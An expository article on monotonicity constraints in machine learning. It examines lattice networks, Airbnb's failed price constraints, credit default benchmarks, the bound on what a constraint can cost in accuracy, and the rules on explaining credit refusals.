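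Seungil You and colleagues report three more problems from what they call a large internet services company, where product groups specified the constraints. In the most interesting one, a model classifies a user's intent from 49 inputs, 19 of them constrained. They trained it on data from the United States and tested it on data from about 20 other countries. The deep lattice network was right for 72.48% of the test cases, compared with 72.01% for an ensemble of small lattices and 72.02% for a min-max network. As on Adult, they didn't test an unconstrained model, so the results don't show whether the constraints helped the models transfer to new countries.

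Gupta and colleagues report that, in their experience, being able to check monotonicity "helps users trust the model". They offer no survey or experiment to support this, and the engineers' requests are evidence only of demand for the guarantee within one company.

### TensorFlow Lattice and other shapes

Google released its lattice code as a free library in October 2017. The announcement, *TensorFlow Lattice* (Gupta, Pfeifer and You, 2017), illustrates the library's purpose with a model that recommends cafés. A flexible model trained on users in Tokyo, where cafés are close together, fits noise in the data and rates a café 10 km away above the same café at 5 km. This mistake rarely matters in Tokyo but leads to bad recommendations in Texas, where distances are longer. A monotonicity constraint on distance prevents it.

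The library can also enforce other shapes, because many reduce to comparisons between table values. Diminishing returns means each step up is smaller than the one before. A calibrator with values 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 at equally spaced points satisfies this, because its steps are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A dominance constraint makes the output respond more strongly to one input than to another, much as Chen and Ye proposed for longer and shorter payment delays. Unimodality allows a single peak or a single valley.

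Trust constraints apply to pairs of inputs. For example, a restaurant's average rating should count for more if it rests on 200 reviews than if it rests on two. *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* (Narayan and Zhao, 2020) expresses this as an order on the four corners of the lookup table. From highest value to lowest, they are a high rating with many reviews, a high rating with few, a low rating with few, and a low rating with many. Values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 would satisfy this order.

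This version of trust conflicts with another plausible constraint, that the score should rise with the number of reviews, because a badly rated restaurant's score falls from 0.4 to 0.1 when it goes from few reviews to many. Milani Fard (2020), announcing a later version of the library, wants both properties in a restaurant example and uses a weaker form of trust, which requires only that the gap in score between high and low ratings be larger when there are more reviews. Both requirements are met if a highly rated restaurant scores 0.6 with few reviews and 0.9 with many, while a badly rated one scores 0.2 and 0.3. More reviews can therefore lower or raise a badly rated restaurant's score, depending on which form of trust the model uses.

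Narayan and Zhao advise caution with constraints on several inputs in deep models. Monotonicity still holds when one layer feeds another, but the effect of other constraints on the final output is harder to work out. For example, a later layer that flattens high scores could shrink the gap that a trust constraint had enlarged.

Evidence that lattice models are used in real products comes almost entirely from Google. Narayan and Zhao show the output of a lattice model "used within Google" but don't name the product. Gupta and colleagues describe live YouTube experiments but don't say whether the model became permanent. Tan writes that lattice methods have been deployed in production ranking systems, but cites only the two original research papers. Google has probably used lattices in production, but how widely, and whether it still does, is not publicly documented.

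The free library now gets little maintenance. Its latest version, 2.1.1, dates from July 30, 2024, according to the *Tensorflow-lattice* page in Safety CLI's vulnerability database. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, shows no later code changes as of October 2025, and an automated check in August 2025 found no activity in the previous 90 days. Anaconda's *tensorflow-lattice* page lists packages from early 2025, but they contain the same version.

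The library also depends on TensorFlow, Google's older machine learning framework, which is winding down. In *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*, Kuppala and Witcher (2026) limit future work to security and bug fixes, compatibility updates, and outside contributions. They list ten companion projects covered by these commitments, and TensorFlow Lattice is not among them. Researchers still use the method, as in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025), but a company adopting the library today should expect to maintain it itself.

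### Airbnb's attempt to make cheaper better

In Milani Fard's restaurant example, the model must not score a "$" restaurant above a "$$" one, because diners typically prefer the more expensive category. Airbnb made the opposite assumption about holiday rentals. *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Ramanathan et al., 2020) describes three attempts to make ranking scores fall as price rises, all of which reduced bookings.

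Guests tended to book places cheaper than the median of the search results they had seen, and earlier improvements to the ranking had coincided with lower average prices. The team suspected that its neural network still undervalued low prices, so it tried to build in the rule that, of two otherwise equal listings, the cheaper one should rank higher.

Their simplest design removed price from the network's inputs and subtracted a separate price term from its score. The term was tanh(wP + b), where P is the logarithm of the price relative to a typical price, and tanh is an S-shaped curve. After training, w was 0.33 and b was −0.9. Since w is positive, the score always falls as price rises, and anyone can plot the exact curve. But the effect of price has the same shape for every listing, whether a hostel bed or a villa. Ranking quality fell even on the training data, which suggests the model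 had become too simple.

The next design let price interact with other inputs. Haldar and colleagues found the lattice networks of You and colleagues elegant, but moving their whole system to lattices would have been a major undertaking. Instead, they fed the negative of P into an ordinary network and squared the weights on every path from price to the output. Squared weights cannot be negative, and the tanh units between them are increasing functions, so the score could never rise with price. A separate part of the network handled the remaining inputs without restrictions.

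In the last attempt, the team replaced the hard constraint with a soft one. Each training example was a pair of listings, one booked and one not. The original objective rewarded the network for scoring the booked listing higher, and the team added a second objective that rewarded it for scoring the cheaper listing higher. They gave the second objective as much weight as they could without hurting ranking quality on past searches.

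| Design | Average price of search results | Bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate price term | −5.7% | −1.5% |
| Network with squared weights | not reported | −1.6% |
| Extra objective for cheaper listings | −3.3% | −0.67% |
| Two-tower network, no price constraint | −2.3% | +0.6% |

The figures come from live tests with users. As at YouTube, past data had been misleading, but here it made the constraint look better than it was. The soft version looked harmless on logged searches because that test only reordered listings that already ranked near the top. When the model ranked the full inventory, it could move up low-priced listings that the old system had ranked far down.

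Haldar and colleagues then examined how the original network used price by drawing individual conditional expectation plots for a sample of searches, with one line per listing. The scores already fell as price rose. They concluded that the network had accounted for the advantage of a lower price all along, and that pushing prices down further had sacrificed quality.

The model that finally increased bookings has two parts, or towers. One describes the ideal listing for a particular guest and search, the other describes an actual listing, and the score depends on the distance between them. Average listings still score lower as their price rises, but the scores of many high-quality listings peak at a certain price, which a monotonicity constraint would prevent.

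A peak can make sense even if every guest would rather pay less, because "all else equal" covers only the model's inputs. Two flats may have the same number of bedrooms, the same rating and the same distance from the centre, while one has a sea view and the other overlooks a car park. The hosts set their prices accordingly, and guests can see the difference in the photographs. If the model has no input for the view, price is the best indicator of it available to the model.

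The best prediction of a listing's appeal can rise with price even though no guest likes paying more, because price can indicate quality. Let a listing's appeal be q − bp, where q is its quality, p its price and b a positive number. For a fixed q, a higher price lowers the appeal. Now suppose that among listings with the same recorded inputs apart from price, average quality rises with price as a + cp. The average appeal at price p is then a + (c − b)p, so the best prediction rises with price if c is larger than b. In that case, requiring the prediction to fall with price would prevent the model from using what price reveals about quality.

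Haldar and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, though they remark that price is a clean, easily learned input while quality and location are much harder to learn. Their experiments also changed more than the direction of the price effect. The separate price term removed all interactions between price and other inputs. Squared weights make a network less flexible, and the team didn't run the same design with ordinary weights for comparison. The extra objective favoured the cheaper listing in every pair, however much the two differed otherwise, so the network learned that cheap listings are better in general, a far stronger claim than "cheaper is better, all else equal".

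The original network's falling scores are another reason for doubt. If it already obeyed the constraint in the searches the team examined, enforcing the constraint should have made little difference there. The designs may therefore account for some of the lost bookings, and a lattice network would have been a fairer test. The peaks in the successful model are better evidence against the constraint itself, although they come from a sample of searches.

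A later change at Airbnb suggests that the team had at first partly misread the booking data. Guests are more likely to book whatever appears near the top, and early models had put cheap listings there because price was easy to learn from. New models trained on those bookings then favored low prices too strongly. When Haldar and colleagues corrected for position, bookings rose by 0.7% and revenue by 1.8%.

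## What constraints cost in accuracy: five credit default datasets

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, by the economist Petr Koklev, comes closer to isolating the effect of the constraint than the Airbnb and lattice work does. Airbnb's designs changed more than the direction of the price effect, and several of the lattice experiments included no unconstrained model. Koklev trained gradient-boosted trees to predict default on five public datasets, with and without constraints, using the XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost libraries.

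Both versions of each model had the same inputs, training cases and test cases. Koklev tuned each version separately over the same grid of settings, with 625 combinations for four datasets and 256 for the largest. The chosen settings often differ. On the Polish company data, for example, the best unconstrained XGBoost model had 2,000 trees up to three levels deep, and the best constrained one had 500 trees up to six levels deep. The benchmark therefore compares each version at its best, which is the choice a lender faces, but the two versions can differ in more than the constraint.

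Koklev defines the price of monotonicity as the relative loss in a performance measure. For AUC,

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints × 100%.

If the constraints lower AUC from 0.780 to 0.771, the relative loss is 0.009 / 0.780, or 1.2%. A negative loss means that the constrained model did better. These percentages look small partly because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. In this example, the unconstrained model beats guessing by 0.280, and the constraints remove 0.009 of that, or 3.2%. Koklev publishes only the losses relative to the full AUC, so readers cannot calculate this second percentage for the real models.

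The second main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. A prediction of 30% gives a squared difference of 0.09 if the borrower repays and 0.49 if they default. Lower scores are better, so the accuracy lost to the constraints is measured as the relative increase in the score.

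To estimate the uncertainty, Koklev drew 1,000 random samples with replacement from each test set and recalculated the accuracy lost to the constraints on each sample. Koklev scored the constrained and unconstrained models on the same samples, so a sample with borrowers who were unusually hard to predict affected both. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

### Results by dataset

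The prices below are averages over the three libraries.

| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs (constrained) | Default rate | Price in AUC | Price in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (online loans) | 829,347 | 8 (3) | 20.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 10 (6) | 6.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 20 (4) | 30.0% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan Credit (credit cards) | 21,000 | 23 (9) | 22.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
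| Polish Bankruptcy (companies) | 7,352 | 64 (41) | 4.7% | 2.4% | 12.9% |

On the two largest datasets, constraints reduce AUC by no more than 0.2% in any library. Lending Club is also the most realistic test, because Koklev trained on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, while the other four datasets use random splits. On Taiwan Credit and Polish Bankruptcy, all six confidence intervals for the loss in AUC exclude zero. The largest loss is 2.9%, for LightGBM on Polish Bankruptcy, with an interval from 1.3% to 4.6%.

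German Credit is too small to show whether constraints reduce accuracy. Its test set has 300 cases, about 90 of them defaults, and the estimated accuracy loss ranges from −0.5% for CatBoost to 1.1% for XGBoost. XGBoost's interval runs from −1.0% to 3.2%, so the true loss could be as large as on Polish Bankruptcy. CatBoost's average loss over all five datasets is 0.6%, against 0.9% for the other two libraries, but this apparent advantage comes from German Credit. Without that dataset, CatBoost and XGBoost both average about 0.9%.

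Koklev suggests that the loss of accuracy from constraints depends on the number of constrained inputs relative to the amount of data. Polish Bankruptcy has 5.6 constrained inputs per 1,000 training cases, far more than the three larger datasets. But German Credit has 5.7, and its estimated loss is close to zero. The German estimate doesn't support the idea, though it is too imprecise to refute it.

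The small-sample explanation also has a theoretical problem. A correct constraint should help most when data are scarce, because it stops the model from fitting chance dips. With plenty of data it should make little difference, since the unconstrained model learns the right shape by itself. A false constraint reduces accuracy at any sample size. The near-zero loss of accuracy on Lending Club is therefore good evidence that its three constraints (on income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio) roughly fit those borrowers. The loss on Polish Bankruptcy suggests that some of its 41 constraints are wrong for some companies.

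At least one of Koklev's constraints looks wrong: the one requiring predicted risk to rise with the ratio of long-term liabilities to equity. A company with liabilities of 50 and equity of 10 has a ratio of 5. If its equity falls to −10, so that it owes more than it owns, the ratio becomes −5, which the constraint treats as an improvement. The model can partly compensate through other inputs, such as equity relative to total assets, so this flaw alone probably doesn't explain the loss of accuracy.

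The number of constraints may also matter because the midpoint rule in some tree libraries forbids more than monotonicity requires, and with 41 constrained inputs it applies to far more of the splits. Adding the Polish constraints a few at a time and training the Lending Club models on only 7,000 loans would help separate these explanations, but the benchmark includes neither of these simple experiments. Polish Bankruptcy has the most inputs, the most constraints and the rarest defaults, and it is the only dataset about companies, so any of these differences could be responsible.

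Each dataset also has only one split into training and test cases, so the confidence intervals account for random variation in the test cases but not in the training cases, and are probably too narrow. The constraints apply only to inputs stored as numbers, which leaves out most categorical inputs. All five datasets are public research collections, which may be cleaner or simpler than a bank's records.

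### Why the Brier score can worsen more than AUC

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it misses changes in their size that leave the order intact. Constraints can cause roughly this kind of change. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) compared XGBoost models with and without constraints on Lending Club data. The constraints pulled the predicted default probabilities towards the average. They also lowered the predictions more for people who went on to default than for people who repaid, which the researchers give as the reason the constrained model did worse. They conclude that the constraints should not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. But lower predictions for future defaulters are bad for the lender.

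Koklev treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, and describes the 12.9% increase on Polish Bankruptcy as a deterioration in calibration. But the Brier score also rises when a model becomes worse at telling cases apart, even if its probabilities remain accurate. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 companies go bankrupt, and a model sorts them into three groups:

| Group | Companies | Bankruptcies | Predicted risk |
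|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Medium risk | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Low risk | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |

Suppose that a constraint prevents the model from separating the first two groups. The model then gives all 100 companies a risk of 30%, and 30 of them go bankrupt. Both models are perfectly calibrated. AUC falls by 1.1%, from 0.772 to 0.763, while the Brier score worsens by 10.9%, from 0.0366 to 0.0406. AUC barely changes because the 100 companies still rank above the other 900. The Brier score changes a lot because the model no longer assigns a higher risk to the 20 companies most likely to fail.

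Something similar may have happened on Polish Bankruptcy. Koklev also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, a ranking measure that gives more weight to how many of the companies flagged as risky actually fail. It fell by 13.6% to 16.4% there, far more than AUC, so the constrained models were clearly worse at picking out the few companies that went bankrupt. Their probabilities may also have been less accurate, but the published figures can't separate the two effects. A table of predicted and observed bankruptcy rates by risk group would make that possible.

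### Who chooses the direction

Koklev chose the direction of each constraint from economic reasoning, earlier research and patterns in the training data, and checked that each input's numerical codes ran in the intended order. He left inputs with ambiguous effects unconstrained. He gives age as an example of an input that modellers should usually leave unconstrained, because risk may fall and then rise with age. An appendix lists all 63 constraints with a reason for each, so readers can dispute each one.

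Two of the nine constraints on Taiwan Credit are open to dispute. Hall (2017), a programming tutorial written with the software company H2O.ai, uses the same data but sets each constraint's direction from the input's correlation with default. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation for the credit limit is −0.154, the strongest apart from the six inputs that record late payments. Customers with higher limits defaulted less often, presumably because the bank gave high limits to customers it considered safe. Hall therefore constrains predicted risk never to rise as the limit increases, while Koklev constrains it never to fall. Koklev's stated reason is that larger limits correlate with higher default risk, but the data show the opposite.

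The two also disagree about marital status, coded as 1 for married, 2 for single and 3 for other. Koklev requires risk to rise with the code because single people default more often on average, but the code's correlation with default is −0.024. Such correlations undercut the reasons Koklev gives, but they can't prove either constraint wrong, because they ignore the other inputs, while a constraint compares customers who are otherwise identical.

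Koklev tested the directions by reversing all of a dataset's constraints at once and retraining the XGBoost models.

| Dataset | Price in AUC, intended directions | Price in AUC, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 2.3% | just under 4% |
| German Credit | 1.1% | 2.5% |

The intended directions did better than the reversed ones on every dataset, although the difference on the German data could again be due to chance. Koklev takes the gap as evidence that the directions are right. But the gap reflects each set of constraints as a whole, and the strongest inputs largely determine it. Reversing the six late-payment inputs on Taiwan Credit would hurt the model badly whether or not the direction for marital status was right, so this test can't detect one or two mistakes among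 nine constraints.

Some commercial software chooses the directions of constraints automatically. According to its documentation, H2O Driverless AI, a tool that builds models with little manual work, constrains an input if its correlation with the outcome is stronger than a threshold, 0.1 by default, and takes the direction from the correlation's sign. Users can override the choice. In DataRobot, a rival product, users set the directions themselves, according to *Constraints (monotonic)*.

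The number of constrained inputs depends heavily on the threshold. With the correlations that Hall reports for Taiwan Credit, the default threshold would constrain seven inputs: the credit limit and the six records of late payment. The H2O documentation also recommends a threshold of 0.01 for a fully monotonic model, which would constrain 21 of the 23 inputs, including sex, age and marital status. Hall's tutorial uses no threshold and constrains all 23. One of them is the oldest bill amount, whose correlation with default is −0.005. In a sample of 30,000 people, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.006 in either direction, so the direction of this constraint is close to random.

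A constraint chosen this way contains no knowledge from outside the data. The model could already learn from the training cases that customers with high limits default less often. The constraint adds the assumption that this average pattern holds for every customer, with all other inputs fixed. This assumption may improve predictions by preventing the model from fitting noise. An expert's constraint might also correct a misleading pattern, but this one can't because it is derived from that pattern. If the Taiwanese bank raised everyone's limit, a model with Hall's constraint could never predict more risk as a result, even if some customers then borrowed more than they could repay.

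An auditor who sees that a model obeys a constraint should therefore ask how the constraint's direction was chosen. If an analyst justified the direction before looking at the data, its agreement with the data is some evidence that the model is sensible, but if software inferred the direction from the data, that agreement was guaranteed.

### A ceiling on the cost

A monotonicity constraint on an input can reduce the accuracy of the best possible model by no more than deleting that input would. For example, a constraint might require that a model's output never fall as income rises. A model that ignores income satisfies this constraint, and the opposite one, because its output is the same at every income. The best model under either constraint is therefore at least as accurate as the best model without income.

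Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, states this as a theorem. Let R be the lowest error achievable with no constraints, R₁ the lowest with constraints on a set of inputs, and R₀ the lowest without those inputs. Then

R ≤ R₁ ≤ R₀, so the cost R₁ − R is at most R₀ − R.

The proof uses only the fact that adding models to a set can't make the best one worse. It holds for any measure of error and for soft constraints, however heavy the penalty, as long as models that ignore the inputs aren't penalized. A constraint can increase error by the full amount the bound allows. For example, if an input is either 0 or 1 and the outcome is always the opposite, a model whose prediction can't fall as the input rises can do no better than one that ignores the input.

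Kriuk tested the argument on 26,681 records of fires in Eurasia. Gradient-boosted trees classified each fire as a controlled burn, an uncontrolled burn or a wildfire. Four constraints, based on textbook physics, prevented predicted severity from falling as temperature or wind increased, and from rising as humidity or rainfall increased. Latitude and longitude were unconstrained. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages performance over the three classes and equals 1 for a perfect model.

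| Available inputs | No constraints | Weather constrained | Weather left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and location | 0.832 | 0.782 | 0.703 |
| Weather only | 0.736 | 0.384 | 0.313 |

With location available, the constraints reduce accuracy by 0.050, and the ceiling is 0.129. Without it, the same constraints reduce accuracy by 0.352, about seven times as much, and the ceiling is 0.423. The loss is smaller with location because location stands in for the local climate, so the model needs the weather inputs less. A small loss can therefore mean either that the constraints are right or that the model hardly uses the inputs they apply to.

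An unconstrained model can be far from monotonic even when constraining it would barely reduce accuracy. When Kriuk made small changes to the weather inputs, the unconstrained model's output moved in the wrong direction in 48% of the cases where it moved noticeably. An auditor who needs a guarantee of monotonicity therefore still has to impose the constraint or verify the model.

The ceiling applies to the best possible model of each kind, which training on limited data doesn't always find. A tree algorithm chooses one split at a time and can pick a constrained input because of a chance pattern, even when the model would do better on new cases without it. Kriuk's experiments contain 318 pairs of models in which, in theory, one must do at least as well as the other. In 18 pairs it did worse, although some of these are the same result counted under several experimental settings. The largest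 violation occurred when sunshine was added as an input with the requirement that severity never rise with it. The score fell from 0.585 to 0.563, although ideal training would have kept the higher score by ignoring sunshine.

In two of the 18 cases, a constrained model did better than the unconstrained one, which ideal training would also rule out. Both occurred in the strictest test, where the model had to classify fires in large areas of the map that were missing from its training data. In that test, the weather inputs raised the unconstrained model's score by only 0.005. Kriuk proposes treating any drop in score below 0.022, the largest violation, as too small to measure in these experiments. He suggests first training one model with all the inputs and another without the inputs to be constrained. If their scores differ by less than the noise, there is no point in measuring how much a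 constraint lowers the score. He trained all his models with the same random seed, so the true noise is probably larger.

The argument also limits the loss of accuracy only on cases like those used to measure it, and better training can't change that. Kriuk notes that a constraint set in the wrong direction can do unlimited damage on other cases.

Koklev didn't train models without the constrained inputs, but his models with reversed constraints give a rough substitute. Noise aside, reversing the constraints can lower AUC no more than deleting the inputs would, so the inputs contribute at least as much AUC as the reversal removes. On Give Me Some Credit, the reversed constraints lowered AUC about 100 times as much as the intended ones, so the intended constraints lost at most about 1% of the inputs' contribution. The same calculation gives about 1.5% for Lending Club. The intended constraints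 reduced accuracy very little on these two datasets, even though the constrained inputs mattered a great deal. On Polish Bankruptcy, the reversed constraints lowered AUC only 1.6 times as much as the intended ones, so the intended constraints may have lost as much as 60% of the inputs' contribution. Training another model on that dataset's 23 unconstrained ratios alone would give a direct estimate.

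## Credit scores that must be explained and validated

Constrained models lost little accuracy on most of the datasets Koklev tested. Lenders also have legal and supervisory reasons to use constraints, since they may have to explain a refusal to the applicant and convince a supervisor that their model is sound. The US and EU rules on explaining refusals don't require monotonicity, but they are easier to follow when the model's inputs move the score in known directions.

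### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, publishes the rules on refusals with official comments in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. These rules give a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must normally be in writing, and it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that the decision followed internal policy is not enough.

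The official comments, also published separately in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, settle several points that matter for complex models. The reasons must be factors that the system actually scored. The lender must give every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear, such as the age of a car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. The lender need not give a fixed number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help.

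The comments describe two of the ways lenders may choose the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. The limit is five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. A lender that discloses these factors must still give its reasons for refusal.

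These duties remained in place through the changes of 2025 and 2026. The CFPB withdrew two circulars on reasons for refusal on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the withdrawal did not change the regulation. One circular, from 2022, dealt with complex algorithms. The other, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), told lenders not to rely on the agency's sample checklist of reasons when those reasons were inaccurate.

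The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026. The changes took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's note *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. They removed the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discrimination because of its results, and changed the rules on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programs. The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists no change to the duty to give reasons.

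The CFPB may also have issued new guidance. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade column, reports that the agency issued Circular 2026-03 on complex algorithms in May 2026. The column may have confused this with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, since both concern complex algorithms and have numbers ending in 03.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

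In the EU, the right to an explanation comes from data protection law. In the leading case, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that heard her case, the information she received even suggested she was creditworthy.

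The Vienna court's expert wanted the firm to disclose the formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed that a person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that it could be sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

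A company can't refuse an explanation just by calling its model a trade secret. It must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the two sides' interests. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

The right covers decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score itself counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains.

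### One refusal, with and without a constraint

Suppose a lender's model awards points for four inputs and approves anyone whose total is at least 300. The table shows one applicant's points with and without a constraint on income. The last column gives the average for applicants who narrowly passed.

| Input | Her record | Points, no constraint | Points, income constrained | Average of narrow passes |
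|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $32,000 | 35 | 51 | 60 |
| Late payments | 2 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Share of credit limit used | 70% | 78 | 78 | 80 |
| Length of credit history | 9 years | 77 | 77 | 65 |
| **Total** | | **280** | **296** | **305** |

Without the constraint, her largest shortfall is 25 points for income, so the lender must give income as a reason. But this model's income curve has a dip, and an otherwise identical applicant with an income of $30,000 would get 55 points for it and pass with exactly 300. The accurate explanation is that her income was too high. Since a US notice need only say "income", she would probably assume it was too low.

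With the constraint, the lender still refuses her, but the main reason is now late payments (10 points short), followed by income (9 points short). When "income" is given as a reason, it can no longer mean that her income is too high. If her points for income are below the comparison group's average, someone in that group has more points for income, and under the constraint that person must also have a higher income. Raising her income to that level would therefore raise her score.

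The constraint also makes it easy to give the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested. Suppose the lender finds she would pass with an income of $96,000. It can then test the midpoint between $32,000 and $96,000, keep the half that contains the lowest passing income, and repeat. Six evaluations narrow this $64,000 range to $1,000, and in this example they show that she would have passed with any income of $37,000 or more. In a model with dips, the same search could find an income that passes, but a higher one might fail.

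### What supervisors and validators look for

Banks also have to defend their models to regulators. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) cites the 2021 model risk handbook of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, and describes conceptual soundness as a key requirement. A conceptually sound model agrees with what people in the field already know, for example that missed payments are a bad sign. Chen and Ye add that regulators would hardly accept a model that violates monotonicity, however accurate, but they cite no case of a regulator rejecting one.

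The credit scoring company FICO uses "palatability" to mean reasonable and acceptable behaviour, and concedes that it is a "fuzzy gray concept". The first part of FICO's blog series *Trusted AI* describes two steps for demonstrating palatability to a regulator. The bank first shows that the features the model has learned are not biased, and then that the output responds reasonably when the inputs change.

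Validators, who check a model independently of its developers, can test some of this quickly if all the inputs are constrained. For example, the longest possible credit history might earn the applicant 80 points, up from 77. Her total would be 299, so no change to the length of her credit history alone could have reversed the refusal. With no late payments, she might instead get 110 points for that input, up from 90, and pass with 316. Marques-Silva and colleagues use monotonicity to compute contrastive explanations for any monotone classifier, which identify small sets of inputs whose change could alter the prediction.

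A validator can also check a whole policy with one evaluation. Suppose the lender wants to refuse everyone with three or more late payments who uses at least 90% of their credit limit. The validator tests the strongest applicant the policy covers: one with exactly three late payments, 90% of the limit used, the highest income and the longest credit history. If the model refuses this applicant, it refuses everyone the policy covers; otherwise, the validator has found a violation.

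These tests only work if the validator already has proof that the model is monotone.

### FICO's constrained neural networks

The second part of FICO's *Trusted AI* explains how the company builds monotonicity into neural networks. It is a vendor's description of its own product and includes no test results.

Every unit in the network has a direction, which FICO calls a polarity. The output's direction is +1. Users give an input +1 if the score should rise with it, −1 if the score should fall, and 0 if it may do either. The hidden units between the inputs and the output get their directions during training. The weight connecting two units must be positive if their directions are the same and negative if they are opposite. If either direction is 0, the weight can be positive or negative.

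In FICO's example, the ratio of payment to balance has direction +1 and feeds a hidden unit with direction −1 through a weight of −2.2. That unit feeds the score through a weight of −1.7. When the ratio rises, the hidden unit falls and the score rises, because the product of the two weights is positive (3.74).

The same holds for every path from a constrained input to the score. Each hidden unit's direction affects the signs of two weights on the path, the one leading in and the one leading out, so it cancels and only the direction the user chose for the input remains. The argument works only if each unit's response never falls as its total input rises and if every hidden unit reached by a constrained input has a direction of +1 or −1.

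After each training step, the software re-estimates the directions of the hidden units. This probably helps the network fit the data. FICO considers it necessary to keep the network from learning relationships that break the constraint, but any fixed choice of +1 and −1 for the hidden units would also guarantee monotonicity, as long as the weights follow the sign rules.

FICO also limits each hidden unit to at most two inputs so that an analyst can inspect what the unit has learned. It claims that neural networks can match or beat the most carefully built scorecards (tables of points like the one above) and take as little as a fortieth of the time to develop. It also claims that training "guarantees the best fit model", which is too strong, because training improves the weights in small steps and can stop at a solution that is better than those close to it but not the best overall.

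### When several inputs change at once

Suppose the refused applicant takes a job that pays $37,000. She needs a car to get there and buys it on credit, so she now uses 85% of her credit limit, up from 70%. She gains 4 points for income and loses 7 for credit use, so her score falls to 293. She acted on one of the reasons in the notice and is now further from approval. The model still satisfies all its constraints, because they don't determine whether the score rises or falls when one input improves and another gets worse.

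The constraint that Chen and Ye proposed in 2023 for pairs of inputs, called pairwise monotonicity, covers some of these cases, such as exchanging a shorter payment delay for a longer one. Let a be the number of serious payment delays, b the number of milder ones, z the other inputs and f the predicted risk. The strong version requires

f(a, b + c, z) ≤ f(a + c, b, z) for all a, b and z, and every c > 0.

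Replacing mild delays with the same number of serious ones can therefore never lower the predicted risk. The weak version requires the inequality only when a and b are equal, which suits comparisons between recent and older events. For someone with no record of applying for credit, a recent application is a worse sign than an old one. But five recent applications are not necessarily worse than two recent and three old ones, since a long pattern of applications may also be risky.

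Adding the weak version to ordinary constraints doesn't always stop a model from giving a borrower a better score for paying later. Chen and Ye trained a model with both kinds of constraint on the *Give Me Some Credit* dataset. The model adds up a separate contribution from each input, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default).

| Number of delays | 30–59 days | 60–89 days | 90 days or more |
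|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

More delays of any one kind always increase the predicted risk, and the same number of longer delays increases it more. But a borrower with one 30-day delay and one 90-day delay gets a total of 0.8 + 1.7 = 2.5. If she lets the shorter delay run past 90 days, she has two 90-day delays and her total falls to 2.2, which lowers her predicted odds of default by about a quarter. Chen and Ye give a similar example with one delay of each kind, where the total falls from 3.9 to 3.4 if the shortest delay runs past 60 days.

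The problem arises because the second delay of each kind adds less than the first. In an additive model, strong pairwise monotonicity would require the smallest step in the 90-day column (0.5) to be at least as large as the biggest step in the 30-day column (0.8). Under this requirement, if the effect of serious delays ever levels off completely, milder delays can have no effect.

Chen and Ye therefore model the three kinds of delay with one joint function. In this version, a 30-day delay and a 90-day delay add up to 2.7, and two 90-day delays to 3.1. Its AUC was 80.2%, compared with 80.0% for the additive version, so the extra constraints did no measurable harm.

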